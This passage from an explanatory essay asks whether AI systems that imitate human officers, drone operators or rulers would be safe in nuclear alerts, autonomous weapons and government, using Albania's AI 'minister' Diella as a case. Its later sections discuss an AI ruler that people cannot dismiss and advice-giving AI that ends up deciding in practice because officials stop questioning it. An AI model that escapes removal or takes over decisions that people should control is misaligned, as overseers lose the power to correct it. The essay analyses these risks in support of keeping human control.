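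Other reasons would apply even if an AI system perfectly copied a good officer. The Assembly fears that AI could reduce human oversight, distort the information people act on and shorten the time they have to respond. In June 1980, duty officers needed several minutes to recognize that their screens were wrong. If both sides' systems responded within seconds, officers would not have those minutes, however good the systems' judgment was.

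The Assembly calls the elimination of nuclear weapons "the only absolute guarantee" against their use, and demands human control until they are eliminated. So it treats human control as a minimum, and doesn't claim that people are reliable or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The French and British phrase "sovereign decisions" may suggest a concern with responsibility, because sovereignty concerns who has the right to decide, but none of these promises settles who would answer for a mistake. A supporter of imitators could therefore fairly argue that governments have rejected today's AI, not a future system that is demonstrably as safe as their officers. However, nobody knows how to demonstrate that an AI system is that safe.

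### Whom could a nuclear imitator copy?

We have some record of how officers judge alarms, mostly from times when nobody expected war, but almost none of how leaders decide whether to order a nuclear strike. Only the United States government has decided to use nuclear weapons, in 1945, against a country that had none. No leader has used them since, and very few can have believed that enemy missiles were on their way.

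An imitator could match this record perfectly by never launching, by launching only when the enemy can't retaliate, or by holding back until it sees convincing evidence of an attack. These rules would lead to very different results in a crisis, but we can't tell from the training data which one the imitator has learned.

Leaders' longer record of smaller nuclear decisions is not reassuring. Since 1945, governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, some of which harmed people nearby. The countries that met in December 2026 were still working out how to help the victims. They agreed on a program to match affected communities with donors but put off setting up a trust fund. Britain had opened an inquiry about the veterans of its own tests only the week before. An AI that imitated the officials who approved the tests could learn that such harm is acceptable and that dealing with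 it can wait for decades.

Officers can cancel an alert or recall bombers, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. However, an imitator would face no more alarms than the officers it would replace, so comparing it directly with them makes more sense here than in AI research.

### Weapons that already choose targets

Outside nuclear command, some decisions have already been delegated to machines. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones capable of striking targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. About 100 countries wanted rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. UN talks ended in November 2026 without binding rules, but with a pledge to discuss new ones for up to two more years.

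An imitator would have better data for drone strikes, because armies have many recordings of what drone operators did. A mistaken strike is irreversible for the people it kills. It can't destroy civilization by itself, but it could start a crisis that does. Suppose that operators and their imitator both strike the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks (an invented rate). If cheap autonomous drones raise the number of attacks from 1,000 to 100,000 a year, the number of mistaken strikes rises from about one to about 100. One of those might hit a nuclear-armed state's radar station or command post, and that state's officers would then have to judge their next alarm during a crisis.

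### A minister with no clear job

Albania's Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use government services online. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would become a minister. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes Diella's main task as overseeing public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and assessing each bid independently. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption."

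Rama also said that he was not handing over final decisions, so Diella may have less authority than that suggests. In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he describes Diella's job as processing data and giving very fast answers, which would make it an adviser with a minister's title.

Diella may not even have started giving advice. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) cites an investigation by Balkan journalists who, almost a year after the appointment, could not tell what Diella did in public tenders. The head of the procurement agency told them the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella an ordinary online service with a human face and a name.

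The government's plans are not entirely clear either. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of next year, but the 7 October headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) puts the start within the autumn. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella presented a purchasing reform in a video message in November, but this is a spokesperson's role.

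So Diella provides no evidence about how safely an AI would govern, but it does show how easily a title can obscure who is in charge. The government never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition asked whether the police would have to arrest the programmer if the minister made a mistake, and has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

An AI that only gives advice can also end up making the decisions in practice, without any change in the law, if officials accept every recommendation because they lack the time or information to question it. Researchers could check for this by counting how often officials reject the AI's advice, and by secretly including some bad recommendations to see whether anyone notices.

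### An official without cousins

Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, and argues that technology has no friends. Diella's avatar made the same point in parliament, saying it had no relatives to favor and no friends to give contracts to.

This would be a weak protection if the system learned from past decisions. Suppose officials gave 60% of road contracts to companies with friends in government, although those companies made the best bid only 20% of the time (invented figures). An imitator trained on these awards would keep favoring the same companies, or others that resemble them, even though it has no friends or relatives of its own.

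Choosing whom an AI system should imitate is a practical problem in Albania. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The courts have not yet ruled on the accusations, and ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella for wrongdoing. But someone has to choose the records that a system like Diella learns from, and that person may have a reason to choose badly.

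Procurement is also a fairly safe place to experiment, because a government can cancel a contract and run the tender again, and the loss is mostly money. A decision to go to war or suspend an election can't be undone that way, and the harm isn't mainly financial.

### Which rulers would an imitator copy?

An AI that imitated heads of government would have to learn from real ones, and many of them were tyrants. Training it on all the available records would overrepresent tyrants, because they tend to stay in power longer. For example, if one ruler in ten is a tyrant who rules for 30 years and the other nine rule for 6 years each (invented figures), tyrants account for about 36% of the years in the data.

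Developers would leave Stalin and Pol Pot out of the training data, but people disagree about which other rulers governed well. A government that trained an AI to rule would probably choose predecessors it admired. It is also hard to know what the better rulers were like, because most of them were constrained by courts, newspapers and political rivals. We can't tell from their records what a copy would do without those checks.

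It would be safer to copy officials who do narrow jobs, such as assessing benefit claims. There are many more of them, their decisions are similar enough to compare, and claimants can appeal.

### Elections and terms of office

Bad rulers eventually leave power because voters or colleagues remove them, their terms run out, or they die. Trofim Lysenko lost his control over Soviet biology only after colleagues removed his supporter Khrushchev in 1964. An AI that imitated Khrushchev would not have aged, and its operators could have kept it running as long as they liked.

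A rough calculation shows how much the ability to remove a government can matter. Suppose a government has a 1% chance each year of adopting a disastrous policy, and that an election every four years has an 80% chance of removing such a government and ending the policy. The policy then lasts about 3 years on average, and the country spends about 3% of its time under one. If a ruler with the same 1% annual chance can't be removed and never changes course, there is about a 40% chance that the country is living under a disastrous policy after 50 years.

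The calculation overstates how well elections limit bad rulers, since the worst rulers often abolish or rig them. Elections also don't guarantee turnover. Rama has governed for more than 12 years and is in his fourth term. The law could limit an AI's term just as it limits a president's. But voters would gain little if their only choice at the end of the term were a newer version of the same system, or if the officials who used to do the work had gone. A government that uses an AI would therefore need a way for people to dismiss it and staff who could take over the next day.

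### How the three compare

| | AI research | Nuclear weapons | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does now | Leads 26% of research and development at Anthropic, by the company's own measure | Some states promise that people decide on use; advice is less protected | In Albania, a minister's title with no clear authority |
| Whom an imitator would copy | Staff of competing companies | Officers, advisers and leaders | Officials and rulers, some of them corrupt or tyrannical |
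| Their record | A few years; some pauses, a dropped pledge | No nuclear exchange in 77 years, several near-misses | Long, and ranging from good government to mass murder |
| Can people undo errors? | Often, if they notice early | An alert, yes; a launch, no | Often, while they can still remove the ruler |
| Would AI make many more decisions? | Yes | Probably not, for nuclear alarms | Possibly |

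Human-level risk per decision is least reassuring in AI research, because the number of decisions grows so quickly and the researchers being imitated are competing to move fast. For nuclear alarms, we can fairly compare an imitator with the officers it would replace, but there is far too little evidence to show that they are equally safe, and a mistaken launch cannot be undone. In government, the answer depends largely on whether people keep the power to reverse decisions. An imitator as fallible as an ordinary official could be acceptable for awarding contracts but far too dangerous as a ruler whom nobody can dismiss.

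Companies have delegated the most to AI in AI research, where competition gives them the strongest reason to delegate. Mistakes in that research may also affect governments and armies, which can build on the same companies' models. Diella already runs on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. If a hurried researcher, or an AI copy of one, leaves a fault in a widely used model, that fault could appear in a ministry and a warning center at the same time.
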